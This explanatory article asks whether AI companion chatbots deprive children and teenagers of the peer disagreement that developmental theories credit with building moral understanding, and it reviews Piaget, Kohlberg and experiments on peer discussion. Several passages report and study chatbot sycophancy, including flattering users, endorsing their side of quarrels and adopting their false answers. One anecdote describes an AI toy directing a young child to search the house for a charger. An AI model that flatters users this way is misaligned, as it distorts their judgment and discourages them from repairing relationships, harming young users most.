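# AI companions and the moral development of children and adolescents

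## The question and the argument behind it

AI companions are chatbots that people talk to as they might to a friend, partner or confidant. Many users are teenagers, and some are younger. Developmental psychologists have long held that children come to understand fairness, harm and obligation partly by disagreeing with other children and having to resolve those disagreements. Some of them now worry that a companion that is always available and mostly agrees will give children less of that experience.

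Suppose a 13-year-old has fallen out with a friend who passed on a secret. That evening, instead of ringing the friend, the 13-year-old describes the quarrel to a companion app. The app replies at once and kindly, and it treats the 13-year-old's account as the whole story because it has no other. After half an hour the matter feels less pressing, and the next day neither child brings it up. The 13-year-old may well have slept better for the conversation, but the friend never gave the other side, nobody apologised, and neither of them had to work out a fair settlement. One such evening hardly matters, but the worry is that a child may have hundreds of them.

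Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed a similar scene to 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and their parents. Each read two short conversations in which a chatbot answers a student whose group has ignored their ideas for a school project. In one, the chatbot writes that it cares and is always there to listen. In the other, it points out that AI has no feelings and keeps to general information. The children rated the warm version higher on trust (3.95 against 3.64 on a five-point scale) and much higher on emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83). Yet both conversations end with the chatbot encouraging the student to speak to the group and the student deciding to try it the next day. Because the children only read the exchanges, the experiment does not show what a real student would do after such a conversation, which is the subject of much of the dispute over companions.

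### What moral development is

Moral development is change with age in how a person judges right and wrong, feels about it and acts on it. Psychologists measure judgment, emotion and conduct separately. To measure judgment, an interviewer typically presents a dilemma and scores the child's reasons more than the verdict. With younger children, the interviewer may ask whether hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. To measure moral emotions, which include guilt, shame and sympathy, researchers ask how the wrongdoer in a story feels, or have parents and teachers fill in questionnaires. Researchers can observe conduct directly, by counting the stickers a child gives away or seeing whether the child cheats at a game after the adult leaves the room.

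Moral judgment and conduct do not always develop together. A teenager may be able to explain why breaking a confidence wrongs a friend, yet not apologise after doing it. An experiment that shows a change in judgment is therefore weak evidence about conduct. This matters because the best-known experiments on chatbots and quarrels measure what people think of a dispute and what they intend to do about it, not what they later do.

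### Companions, friction and sycophancy

An AI companion is a chatbot that its maker builds, or its user treats, as a partner in an ongoing social relationship. Some researchers consider only the design. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about teenagers and chatbots, defines companions as systems designed to sustain such a relationship through memory, personalisation and emotionally responsive conversation. Kim and colleagues also consider use, so they include apps such as Character.AI and Replika, as well as ChatGPT when a young person talks to it about their day or shares feelings. The broader definition suits a question about development because the 13-year-old could take the quarrel to either kind of app, but survey figures vary considerably with the definition used.

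ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, but a child can also use it as a companion. A pupil might ask it for help with fractions and later talk to it about a broken friendship. It becomes a companion only if the pupil makes a habit of the second kind of conversation.

An AI toy puts a conversational system inside a doll or stuffed animal, often for children too young to type. Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026), in *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, describe two children, aged five and six, who named such a toy Gremmy and tucked it into a doll bed beside their other animals. When the battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that the child fetch an adult, and the child began searching the house. A voice assistant such as Amazon's Alexa mainly carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song or setting a timer. Children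 already credited voice assistants with human qualities, as *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* notes, but chatbots built on large language models (the technology behind ChatGPT) can keep up open-ended talk and give an impression of continuity from one day to the next. The boundary between these products is fading as companies put language models into both speakers and toys.

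Friction is the resistance another person creates through needs, disagreement, criticism or the ability to leave. It includes more than conflict. A friend who is too tired to listen creates friction without a quarrel.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when this is not warranted. It is easiest to measure where a right answer exists. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested for it by adding a false belief to a question ("I think the answer is X") and checking whether a model that had answered correctly switched to the user's mistake. When there is no established answer, as in a quarrel between friends, researchers compare the chatbot's verdict with what other people say about the same conduct, so the measure depends on which people they ask.

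A chatbot without sycophancy could still offer a child little friction. Shah and Murphy-Reuter accept that a conversational system may disagree with a child, but they argue that it has no needs of its own to negotiate and no feelings for the child to hurt.

### The argument in four premises

The worry is easier to test once its steps are separate.

1. Peer conflict, meaning open disagreement between children or adolescents of roughly equal standing, contributes to moral understanding.
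2. AI companions do not supply such conflict.
3. Using companions reduces a young person's conflict with peers, or the willingness to work through it.
4. Nothing else makes up the loss.

If all four hold, young people who rely on companions will come to understand fairness, harm and obligation less well than they otherwise would.

Premise 1 goes back to the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children learn things from equals that they cannot learn from adults' orders. It covers both calm and angry disagreement, and does not imply that more quarrelling is always better. Premise 2 is about products, which change; a company could train a companion to argue. Premise 3 covers two possibilities that people often confuse. A companion may take up time that a child would have spent with other children, or it may leave that time intact but change what the child does with it. In the second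 case, the 13-year-old still sees the friend at school every day but no longer tries to sort things out.

Premise 4 usually goes unstated. Parents, siblings and teachers also disagree with children, and if they provide enough of the same experience, premises 1 to 3 could all be true without giving much support to the conclusion.

The argument needs every premise to be true, so moderate doubts compound. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were true would be about 24 per cent. The premises are matters of degree, so this figure is not a real estimate, but it shows why it is risky to accept the conclusion just because each step sounds reasonable.

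A separate worry, which does not depend on lost conflict, is that a companion may change a young person's moral judgment directly by what it says. If it tells the 13-year-old that the friend behaved badly and that no apology is due, the 13-year-old may keep believing this even if the two children later argue the matter out at length. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left adults more certain that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to repair it. That result also bears on premise 3, since someone who sees no need for repair will not attempt it. A companion could instead influence moral judgment for the better by giving good advice.

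Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, suggest that manners may carry over as well as opinions. Users don't need to be polite or apologise to a chatbot, and those who get used to this may start to treat other people the same way, an effect the paper calls norm leakage. It cites experiments in which 1,261 participants all interacted with GPT-4, but some were told it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Those who thought it was an AI wrote more demandingly and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work more harshly. The difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most such evidence is short-term, and that some users may instead practise patience or empathy with a chatbot.

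### Perry's defence of friction

Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, states the worry most clearly. Her two-page commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), appeared in *Science* on 26 March alongside the published version of the article by Cheng and colleagues. Perry considers social friction, by which she means pushback, criticism and misunderstanding, essential to moral growth, according to the Miami Herald's *AI flattery undermining our ability to handle criticism, study finds*. She argues that people are imperfectly attuned to one another, and that the resulting difficulties deepen their relationships and moral understanding. An AI that agrees unconditionally removes this opportunity for growth. She singles out young people and the socially isolated, who may hear only their own distorted views repeated back to them.

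Perry puts it more simply in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*: "It doesn’t make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it." In a passage that appears in Neuroscience News' *How AI “Sycophancy” Warps Human Judgment*, she also writes that solutions to the problem are "unlikely to arise organically from current market incentives", because measures of user engagement do not naturally line up with anyone's long-term development.

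Perry argues both that friction with other people teaches and that flattery distorts judgment. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues address only the claim about flattery, since they compared flattering replies with franker ones and did not vary how much friction participants met from other people. The claim that friction produces moral growth comes from developmental psychology, and the evidence for it has to come from that field.

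Psychologists who study adolescents make similar claims. In Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026), the researcher Ha lists conflict resolution and perspective-taking among the skills that teenagers typically learn through emotionally charged interactions with peers, romantic partners and family. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, goes further in Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth*. She raises the possibility that because AI has no needs or preferences, using it could make young people more self-centred and harm their moral character.

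### Two replies

People who see a use for companions mostly dispute premise 3, arguing that companions add to human contact or prepare users for it. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025), which also sets out the risks, describes the hope as constant support without judgement, relief from loneliness and "space to practice social skills". According to Spark & Stitch Institute's *When Friendship Goes Frictionless*, most young people are probably experimenting and moving on, or using the tools in ways that complement their friendships. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* cites earlier research in which companions helped users practise difficult conversations before having them with people. The 13-year-old might type out three ways of saying "I was hurt that you told her" and pick the least accusing.

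If that is the usual pattern, premise 3 fails, and the opposite may even be true for a shy child who would otherwise have said nothing. Whether the companion helps then depends on whether the child goes on to have the conversation with the friend. Maheux grants that practice with a chatbot makes sense for some young people, but holds that the benefit disappears unless they apply what they practiced with real people. Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, reports that children in his practice who struggle socially often become over-involved with companions and find it harder to carry skills back into the world. Psychiatrists tend to see the cases that went badly, so his report shows that rehearsal can fail but is weak evidence of how often it does. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* takes a middle position, attributing the developmental risk to long-term, exclusive reliance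 on companions and to their current design, rather than to AI as such.

The other reply disputes premise 1 and comes more from developmental psychologists than from people who write about chatbots. Albert Bandura held that children learn much of their conduct by watching and imitating others, including parents and older siblings. Elliot Turiel found that children distinguish moral rules from mere conventions earlier than the older stage theories had predicted. On these views, the 13-year-old already has a good deal of moral understanding before the quarrel and can gain more from other sources. Nor does every conflict teach something worth learning, as cases of prolonged bullying show. A more modest premise is that peer conflict helps when children work it through, as one source of moral growth among several. This version is easier to defend and less alarming, since premise 4 then needs much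 more support.

Neither reply addresses the worry about direct influence, because a teenager who has plenty of friends and uses a companion only occasionally can still take bad advice from it.

### Children and adults in the evidence

Premise 1 rests mainly on studies of children and adolescents, most of which were done before today's chatbots existed. The evidence for premise 2 comes from testing chatbots, sometimes with adults' posts and sometimes with invented young users. Clark, for instance, tested ten chatbots by posing as a troubled teenager. Premise 3 draws on surveys of teenagers about how they use companions, but the experiments in which a chatbot changed people's willingness to repair a relationship used adults, as Sparks (2026) makes clear in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That’s Bad for Students*. The worry about direct influence relies on the same adult experiments,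 and Gu and colleagues list the role of age and development among the open questions.

Researchers have long studied families and schools, and their work can support Premise 4, but they did not study what happens when an AI companion joins the household. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe a review in which the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital examined more than 30 public documents on children and AI. Only 5.26 per cent, or about two documents, dealt with relationship formation and attachment.

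There is little direct observation of children. Jennifer Watters, who teaches third grade in Queens, told Sparks that pupils who use chatbots for emotional support have become less willing to solve problems among themselves. Her account matches premise 3, and she sees the children every day. But it is one teacher's impression, and pupils who already dislike confrontation may be the ones who turn to chatbots.

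Cinoo Lee, who worked on the sycophancy experiments, thinks the implications could be more serious for children and teenagers than for the adults she studied. That is a reasonable guess, because they have had much less practice at seeing a quarrel from the other side. But the adult results could also overstate the effect on young people. An adult can let a friendship lapse after bad advice, whereas a 13-year-old will probably see the friend in class the next morning, and a teacher may insist that they talk.

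## How disagreement between equals could teach fairness

Premise 1 needs an explanation of why a dispute with another child would improve a child's understanding of fairness. Developmental psychologists have proposed several, which differ over what the child learns and what causes the learning. A playground dispute illustrates the differences.

Two eight-year-olds, Nadia and Tom, are kicking a ball against a school wall. They take turns, and whoever misses the ball loses one of their five lives. Tom's kick hits a drainpipe, the ball flies sideways and Nadia misses it. She says drainpipe shots don't count. Tom says they do, because he lost a life to one a few minutes ago and nobody objected. Nadia has one life left. They have ten minutes of break left, no adult is watching, and neither child has anyone else to play with.

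### Piaget and the game of marbles

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget started from a game much like this one. He asked boys in Geneva and Neuchâtel to teach him marbles, pretending that he had forgotten how to play. Then he asked each boy to invent a new rule, and whether it would be fair and other children could play by it. He also asked whether people had always played the way they did now, and who had made up the rules.

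Boys of four or five copied older boys' moves at marbles but played for themselves, and two of them might both announce that they had won. From about seven they tried to keep to common rules, though playmates gave conflicting versions when Piaget asked them separately. By 11 or 12 they knew the rules in fine detail and seemed to enjoy debating them. Their ideas about where rules come from also changed. Some younger boys told him that nobody could ever change the rules, which God, the head of state or their own fathers had handed down. Yet these boys broke the rules all the time. The older ones thought players could change a rule if everyone agreed, and they followed the rules much more closely.

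Piaget gave two causes for the younger boys' reverence, which reinforce each other. Until the age of seven or eight, he argued, a child does not separate moral rules from physical laws. The child thinks the sun stays away at night because it must not come out, and boats float because they have to. Parents also give orders, such as to have a bath before bed, for reasons the child cannot grasp, and these orders seem as fixed as the sunrise. Respect runs one way, from child to adult, and doing right comes to mean obeying. Piaget called this heteronomy, or rule by someone else.

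When two equals disagree, neither has authority over the other, so each has to compare the other's view with their own. Piaget thought that only this kind of cooperation could free a child from egocentrism, by which he meant a young child's failure to notice that other people see things differently. He also thought it taught children to consider intentions. In a pair of his stories, one boy breaks fifteen cups by accident and another breaks one cup while trying to take some jam. Younger children often thought the boy who broke fifteen cups was naughtier. Piaget believed that children start to look past the damage only after they have regularly had to consider another person's point of view.

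If a teacher ruled that drainpipe shots don't count, the game would restart, and Nadia and Tom would have learned what the teacher wants. With no teacher there, neither can force a rule on the other. Whatever rule they settle on will hold only because both agreed to it, so it will also bind whichever of them it hurts next. On Piaget's account, children learn fairness by reaching agreements like this, which requires them to have equal power.

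Equality here describes how two people deal with each other, so an adult can sometimes treat a child as an equal. Piaget accepted that adults have the same good effect when they discuss a question with a child as equals and work out the answer together, but he thought they rarely did this. He compared the average parent to an unintelligent government that keeps piling up laws. His evidence for this was thin, as he more or less admitted. It came from novels, Edmund Gosse's memoir of his father, the memories of people in psychoanalysis, and what he had seen of families on trains on Sunday evenings. The claim that children learn from equals what they cannot learn from orders is therefore better supported than the claim that parents mostly give orders.

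### Kohlberg and the better argument

Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, took up Piaget's work in the 1950s and found parts of it wrong. In an encyclopedia article, *Moral Development*, he reports that American children become less rigid about the rules of games between the ages of five and twelve, but come to see moral rules and laws as more fixed. Piaget had also expected every child to reach a morality of fairness unless prevented by unusually coercive parents, a coercive culture or a lack of cooperation with peers. The last of these is close to today's worry about companions. But Kohlberg reports that researchers had not found that taking part in a peer group helped children advance in the ways Piaget described, such as judging an act by its intention. This is a bigger problem for premise 1 than the finding about rules.

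Kohlberg agreed that social experience drives moral judgment but explained differently how it does so. He gave boys moral dilemmas and sorted their reasons into six stages. In the best-known dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that his dying wife needs and he cannot afford. Children at stage 1 reason about punishment, at stage 2 about what each person gains from the exchange, and at stage 3 about other people's feelings and approval. The later stages, which few children reach, involve law, rights and universal principles.

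In Kohlberg's view, children move from one moral stage to the next partly through role-taking. To play a part in a family, a class or a game, children have to imagine what the others expect and how the others see them. Tom cannot play the wall game without some idea of what Nadia will try to do. As children play more parts, their idea of fairness has to accommodate more viewpoints.

The other part of the mechanism is that disagreement unsettles a child's judgment. *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (Kohlberg, 1971) describes this as a method for teachers, but the steps are the same anywhere. A child meets a problem that their present principles cannot solve and becomes dissatisfied with those principles. The child then argues about the problem with peers, some of whom reason slightly better. Children can usually follow reasoning one stage above their own, and they tend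 to prefer it when they do. So when two children a stage apart argue, the less advanced child tends to move toward the other's reasoning, while the more advanced child understands the opposing reasons but is not persuaded.

Giving a child the right answer isn't enough. When Kohlberg's son was six, he said the only reason people don't steal is that they are afraid of the police. Kohlberg explained that most people think stealing is wrong and would not want others to take their things. The boy replied that "it's sort of crazy not to steal if there were no police". A father's anecdote about one child is weak evidence, but it illustrates Kohlberg's point, since his son heard the better argument and could not yet see why it was better.

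Kohlberg (1976), in *Psychoanalytic and Cognitive-Developmental Approaches to Moral Education*, places a boy in second grade, about the age of Nadia and Tom, between stages 2 and 3. The boy had become upset when his teacher called books a child's best friend, because dogs care about you and books don't. Suppose that Nadia still reasons at stage 2 and offers Tom the next doubtful shot if she gets this one. Tom, a little ahead of her, answers that she would have been hurt if he had changed a rule just as she was winning. Nadia can follow this but has no reply, and her own offer may start to look inadequate. She has learned a better kind of reason from an argument just beyond her own.

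Equal power plays little part in this explanation. In Kohlberg's experimental classes, a teacher clarified and supported the more advanced arguments, and Piaget might have thought this defeated the purpose. Children on a playground may also reason at the same stage. If Nadia and Tom do, they could argue until the bell without either changing their mind.

Kohlberg found that popular American children reasoned at higher stages than children whom their classmates did not choose, and this difference was more striking than the one between middle-class and working-class children. But in *Moral Development* he traces part of the popular children's advantage to the home, such as whether parents share decisions and point out the consequences of what a child does. Popularity may also result from better moral reasoning, since a child who understands other people's views probably makes friends more easily.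 He concludes that family, peer group and wider institutions all give children practice in role-taking and push development in the same direction. If he is right, a child who spends less time with peers loses less than Piaget's theory implies.

### Friendship as something two children build

A single argument can teach what Kohlberg describes, but in 1980 the American psychologist James Youniss was more interested in what happens when the same two children have to deal with each other again the next day. He combined Piaget's account of equals with that of the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan, who thought that people first come to care about someone else's needs as much as their own through a close friendship in late childhood.

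Youniss asked children to tell stories about one person being kind or unkind to another. When the other person was an adult, kindness mostly meant being polite or obeying. Between friends it meant sharing and playing together, and older children also described noticing that a friend lacked something and helping. He concluded that children enter their parents' world on terms that already exist, but have to work out the terms of a friendship themselves. At first they rely on strict exchange, returning both favours and shoves in kind. This works well while both are being nice, but once one of them isn't, each unkind response justifies the next, and the friendship can end over something minor. To avoid this, friends have to turn exchange into a principle that both follow even when one has just been let down.

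A few minutes ago, Tom accepted losing a life off the same drainpipe, so he and Nadia already have a short history. If she wins now by refusing to budge, he can do the same tomorrow, and both of them know it. Because they will meet again, they can learn what friends owe each other, including how to repair things after one of them has been unfair.

Robert Selman, a colleague of Kohlberg's, studied how children handle such moments. Kohlberg mentions Selman's stages of friendship as a parallel to his own stages of moral judgment. Selman also described levels of negotiation, each requiring a fuller grasp of the other person's point of view than the last. At the lowest level, Nadia grabs the ball or runs off. At the next, she orders Tom to replay the shot, or gives way because he is louder, so one child's will decides the matter. Above that, she bargains. At the highest level, they look for a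 rule that will keep the game worth playing for both, which requires each to consider what the other wants and how the quarrel looks from outside.

Children move back and forth between these levels. A child may negotiate well with one friend and badly with another, or know what would be fair and grab the ball anyway. In Selman's account, children learn better methods when the cruder ones fail. Grabbing gets Nadia the ball but ends the game, and ordering works only on a child who will take orders. To learn this, she needs a partner who resists, and who can do so in ways she does not expect. Some children need help to learn this way. For those who had great trouble making friends, Selman and his co-workers developed pair therapy, in which an adult sits with two children while they play and helps them through their disputes.

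### Seeing that someone is hurt

Piaget and Kohlberg thought that young children confuse what is wrong with what adults punish. Elliot Turiel, Larry Nucci, Judith Smetana and Melanie Killen, who developed social domain theory, think that children can tell the two apart much earlier, often by the age of three or four. They think children sort social life into three domains. Moral matters concern harm, fairness and rights. Conventions, such as calling a teacher by her surname, depend on what a group or an authority has decided. Personal matters include which friends to choose.

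Children learn to tell moral rules from conventions by seeing what follows an act. When a child pushes another off a swing and the other child falls and cries, the one who pushed can connect the push with the pain, even if no adult says a word. A child who gets pushed off learns this faster. When a child calls the teacher by her first name, nothing happens until somebody objects and cites a rule. Children infer from many such episodes that pushing would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, while using her first name would be fine if she allowed it.

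The drainpipe dispute belongs to both the conventional and the moral domain, which may be why it is hard to settle. Whether drainpipe shots count is a convention, and the game would work either way. But changing the rule just when you would lose a life is unfair to the other player. Nadia may be arguing about the rule while Tom is complaining about how she has treated him. If she sees that he is really upset, and remembers how it felt when someone did this to her, she may separate the two questions. If Tom says that she can't play any more, he raises another moral question, because he is now harming Nadia by excluding her. Killen has studied exclusion at length.

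In this theory, children learn from seeing how an act affects someone who can be hurt. Peer conflict has a smaller role than in Piaget's theory. Nadia and Tom already knew that cheating and hitting are wrong when they arrived at the wall, and the quarrel gives them practice in applying this to a mixed and unfamiliar case. Tom could get some of the same experience from an older sister who cries when he breaks her things. A teacher can also help by pointing out what a child has missed.

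### Giving reasons to a partner one needs

Michael Tomasello, who has compared young children with chimpanzees for several decades, puts cooperation before conflict in his account of fairness. He argues that by about the age of three, children can form a joint goal with a partner and think of the two of them as "we". Each has a part to play and needs the other to succeed. In his view, they therefore come to feel that partners deserve equal treatment and that either may fairly protest if the other fails to do their part. Tomasello traces this to early humans who had to find food together and could choose whom to work with. Nobody can test that proposal directly, but his account of children does not depend on it.

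Disagreement matters because partners have to decide what to do next. Neither can command the other, so each has to offer reasons, and a reason works only if it appeals to something both accept. Tom has no reason to replay the shot just because Nadia wants to win, but he does if she says "Nobody could have reached that," because he would say the same in her place. He can then point out that nobody could have reached the earlier shot that cost him a life, so by her own standard she owes him something. They might agree to replay every drainpipe shot from now on and to give Tom his life back, which neither had in mind when the argument began.

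A child who does this often enough learns to check a demand against a shared standard before making it. For Tomasello, this learning depends on the child needing her partner. Nadia looks for a reason that Tom can accept because he can walk away, and the game stops without him. If she could immediately replace him with an equally good player who accepted all her rules, she would have little cause to look for one.

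### Objections to the theories

Kohlberg has attracted most of the criticism. Macmillan's *Children's Moral Values*, a textbook chapter, lists objections including that he neglected culture and gender and underestimated young children. Carol Gilligan, the best-known critic on gender, had worked with Kohlberg. She argued in 1982 that his stages, which he had drawn from interviews with boys, rank impartial justice above care for particular people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* covers the dispute in a separate section. Later reviews found little difference between the sexes in stage scores, which answers the complaint that the scale marks girls down, but the scale could still overlook care. For example, Nadia might be right about the drainpipe but let Tom have the point because she sees he has had a miserable morning, and she would get little credit for that on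 a scale of justice reasoning.

In 1976 Kohlberg based morality on empathy as well as justice. Care is also central to Youniss and Sullivan, who gave peers at least as large a role as he did. The objection therefore counts more against Kohlberg's scale than against premise 1, though it does affect how far the scale can measure what children gain from one another. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, who are followers of Kohlberg, argue in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (1999) that theories like his are most useful for "macromorality", meaning the institutions, rules and roles that structure a society, as distinct from "micromorality", which concerns people's everyday dealings face to face. A fight over a drainpipe and a teenager's quarrel over a secret both belong to micromorality, so a rise in a child's stage score is indirect evidence about how children handle either.

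A child who argues well about fairness may still cheat. In the 1920s the American researchers Hartshorne and May found only a weak link between what children knew about right and wrong and whether they cheated when they thought nobody would find out. Kohlberg responded with a study of 100 sixth-graders, in which 75 per cent of those below his two highest stages of moral judgment cheated, compared with 20 per cent of those who had reached them. But most of the children were below those stages, and he had acknowledged in an earlier encyclopedia article that younger subjects did not show this relation between moral judgment and cheating. He therefore had no good evidence that better reasoning improves the conduct of eight-year-olds.

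In 1971 Kohlberg dismissed character education, the direct teaching of traits such as honesty, as a "bag of virtues". Snarey and Samuelson (2014) describe his mature approach as drawing on both character education, a tradition that owes much to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, and Piaget's tradition of discussion and collaboration between peers.

The cultural objection is that these theorists mistook the habits of Western schoolchildren for human development. Kohlberg claimed that his stages were universal, and he had travelled to test this. In Taiwan he asked boys whether a man should steal food for his starving wife, and many said yes, because a funeral costs a lot. Boys in an Atayal village, where funerals mattered less, said that the man needed his wife to cook for him. Kohlberg saw both answers as stage 2 reasoning with different local content. The early stages came in the same order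 in the United States, Taiwan, Mexico and Turkey. The two highest stages did not appear in the villages, which critics take as a sign that he had put the outlook of educated Westerners at the top.

Premise 1 does not depend on the highest stages, which children seldom reach anywhere. But a common order of stages does not show that arguing with peers moves children through them. Parents, siblings or children's own growing intelligence might do so instead. Childhood also does not everywhere consist of time spent with equals and no adult nearby. In many farming communities, children spend their days in mixed-age groups, with older ones in charge of younger ones. If these children acquire a sense of fairness just as well, strict equality can hardly be essential, though some give and take may be. Domain theorists have had more success abroad than Kohlberg. Researchers have found their central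 distinction, between harm and convention, among children in many countries, though domain theorists and cultural psychologists still disagree about where the line falls.

### The features that do the teaching

The theorists do not agree on which ingredient is essential. A partner who argued well but had nothing to lose might be enough for Kohlberg but useless on Tomasello's account. They also do not explain how to work out how much is lost when one ingredient is missing. Together, though, they identify six features of the dispute at the wall, and a chatbot can have or lack each of them independently.

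1. Nadia and Tom have equal power. Neither can settle the matter by rank, so a rule holds only if both accept it. Piaget and Youniss put most weight on this.
2. Both have a real stake. Each loses something if the other's rule wins, and a concession costs the child who makes it.
3. Neither can dictate the other's reply. Tom has his own view of what happened and can refuse, or raise a point that Nadia had not considered. All the theories that rely on argument or negotiation assume this.
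4. One of them may have a better reason, close enough to the other's thinking for the other to follow it. This is Kohlberg's requirement, and the one that depends least on who supplies the reason.
5. Each can see what their conduct does to someone who can be hurt, and can be hurt in return. Social domain theory depends on this.
6. They need to go on playing together, and either could walk away. Youniss and Tomasello both rely on this combination, which gives each child a motive to find terms that the other can accept.

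## Experiments on moral discussion between peers

A quarrel like Nadia and Tom's is hard to arrange, and harder to repeat in the same form with fifty pairs of children. Psychologists testing premise 1 have therefore mostly given people a story about someone else's problem, asked them to discuss it, and checked whether they reasoned better about a similar story afterwards. These studies are the most direct evidence that disagreement with equals improves moral judgment, but they include very little evidence about conduct.

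### Dilemmas in the classroom

The earliest work took place in schools. Moshe Blatt, a student of Kohlberg's, ran classes in which pupils aged roughly 11 to 16 argued about moral dilemmas, and he and Kohlberg published the results in 1975. Many pupils scored higher on Kohlberg's stages by the end of the course, while pupils in comparison classes changed little.

Teachers drew out pupils' reasoning and helped them resolve moral conflicts, but they were not supposed to moralise, according to ASCD's *Synthesis of Research In Search of Effective Character Education*. Many also followed the "+1" convention, used in Kohlberg's experimental classes, of supporting arguments one stage above the pupils' own. *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* treats this convention as particularly controversial. The convention also weakens the results as evidence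 about peers, since a pupil who improved may have learned from the teacher.

When regular teachers took over the discussions, Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1977) found substantial stage change in some classrooms but not in others (*Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers*). Change was associated with the number of discussions a class held, among other factors.

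*Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) pooled 55 studies and found that dilemma discussion had a modest effect overall. All 55 studies used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read a dilemma and rate the importance of each consideration on a list. Recognising a good reason on a list is easier than producing one in an argument. The youngest participants were in junior high school, so the review provides no evidence about eight-year-olds.

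A class that discusses dilemmas for weeks differs from other classes in many ways. *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning* (Kruger, 1992) describes two experiments from the 1970s that narrowed down which differences might explain a change in moral reasoning. In one, groups that had to reach agreement on a dilemma changed more than groups that only discussed it, and more than people who thought about it alone. In the other, pairs who argued about a dilemma until they agreed changed more than people who listened to moral arguments without taking part. Having to reach agreement seems to help, much as Piaget would have expected, although most participants in this line of research were adults.

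### Replies that work on the other person's reasons

In *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development*, the American psychologist Marvin Berkowitz describes the six years he spent studying thousands of pages of transcripts with John Gibbs and John Broughton. They wanted to find what distinguished discussions that led to moral development from those that did not. They settled on transactive discussion, in which each speaker extends, questions or refutes the other's reasoning.

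Suppose Nadia says that drainpipe shots shouldn't count because nobody can tell where the ball will go. Tom might answer that they do count and that she is a bad loser. This reply is not transactive, because he disagrees without addressing her reason. He might instead say that nobody could tell where the ball would go when he lost his life either, so by her rule he should get it back. Here he responds transactively by applying her reason to a case she left out. Agreement can also be transactive, as it would be if Tom accepted what she said and added that the same must go for shots that hit the drain cover.

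In 1983 Berkowitz and Gibbs compared pairs of adults whose moral reasoning had advanced after a discussion with pairs whose reasoning had not, and found that transactive talk distinguished the first group. William Damon and Melanie Killen had reported a similar result in 1982 for children aged five to nine talking in groups of three. According to Kruger's summary, the children who advanced were those who both made transactive remarks to their partners and received them.

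Neither pair of researchers assigned people to talk transactively, so this kind of talk may be a sign of improving moral reasoning rather than its cause. People whose reasoning was already about to improve may also be more inclined to engage with what a partner says.

### Friends compared with mothers

Piaget claimed that children argue with equals and defer to adults. Kruger and Tomasello (1986) tested this in *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults*. In their study, 48 girls aged 7 and 11 discussed moral dilemmas with either their mothers or another girl of the same age. Transactive remarks made up a larger share of the girls' turns with peers than with mothers. The mothers asked many questions, and their daughters mostly explained themselves in reply.

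Kruger's 1992 experiment, unlike the earlier study, measured whether the girls' reasoning improved after the discussion. She recruited 48 girls aged 7 to 10 from Girl Scout troops around Atlanta. Each had a friend and a mother who were both willing to take part, and Kruger randomly assigned one of them to be the girl's partner. At the girl's home, with the experimenter out of the room, the pair discussed two stories about fair sharing until they agreed on the best solution. Before and after the discussion, the girl answered questions about a similar story on her own. Kruger scored the girl's reasons on a scale whose levels were ten points apart. Giving "Sally is a girl" as a reason to share with Sally would score ten points.

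The average score of girls who talked with a friend rose from 32.77 to 35.34, while that of girls who talked with their mothers rose from 31.97 to 32.46. The final gap of 2.9 points is more than half a standard deviation, which is respectable for one conversation, but 0.8 points of it existed at the start. Kruger also used a one-tailed test, which considers only a difference in the predicted direction. On the more usual two-tailed test, the result would have only just reached significance. The result is promising, but it comes from a small sample and a single visit.

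In Kruger's transcripts, girls made transactive remarks about equally often with either partner, but they commented on the other person's idea in 12 per cent of their turns with friends, against 3 per cent with their mothers. Kruger concluded that children benefit from reasoning actively, and that talk between equals leaves more room for it. Yet pairs of friends who commented more on each other's ideas did not score higher afterwards (the correlation was -0.14). Among mothers and daughters, the correlation was strongly positive, at 0.60. So the girls who seemed to gain most from this kind of talk were those whose mothers let their daughters contradict them. These correlations are tentative, because each group had only 24 pairs and Kruger drew up the categories after looking at the data. If they are right, an adult who is willing to argue with a child as an equal can give the child much of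 what Piaget expected from a friend.

Younger children show the same contrast between partners. In *Children's reasoning with peers and parents about moral dilemmas*, Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello (2019) studied 72 German children, half aged four and half aged six. In one story, two children promise each other to stay on the see-saw until lunch. Then Max, who isn't good at the swings, asks for a push. One child keeps the promise and the other goes to help. Each pair had to divide five gemstones between the two characters according to who had done the right thing. Because the number was odd, they had to favour one character.

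Four-year-olds used 48 per cent of the reasons they gave a friend to challenge what the friend had said, compared with 7 per cent of those they gave a mother. For six-year-olds, the figures were 33 and 4 per cent. Children also volunteered nearly all their reasons when with a friend, whereas mothers had to ask for many of them.

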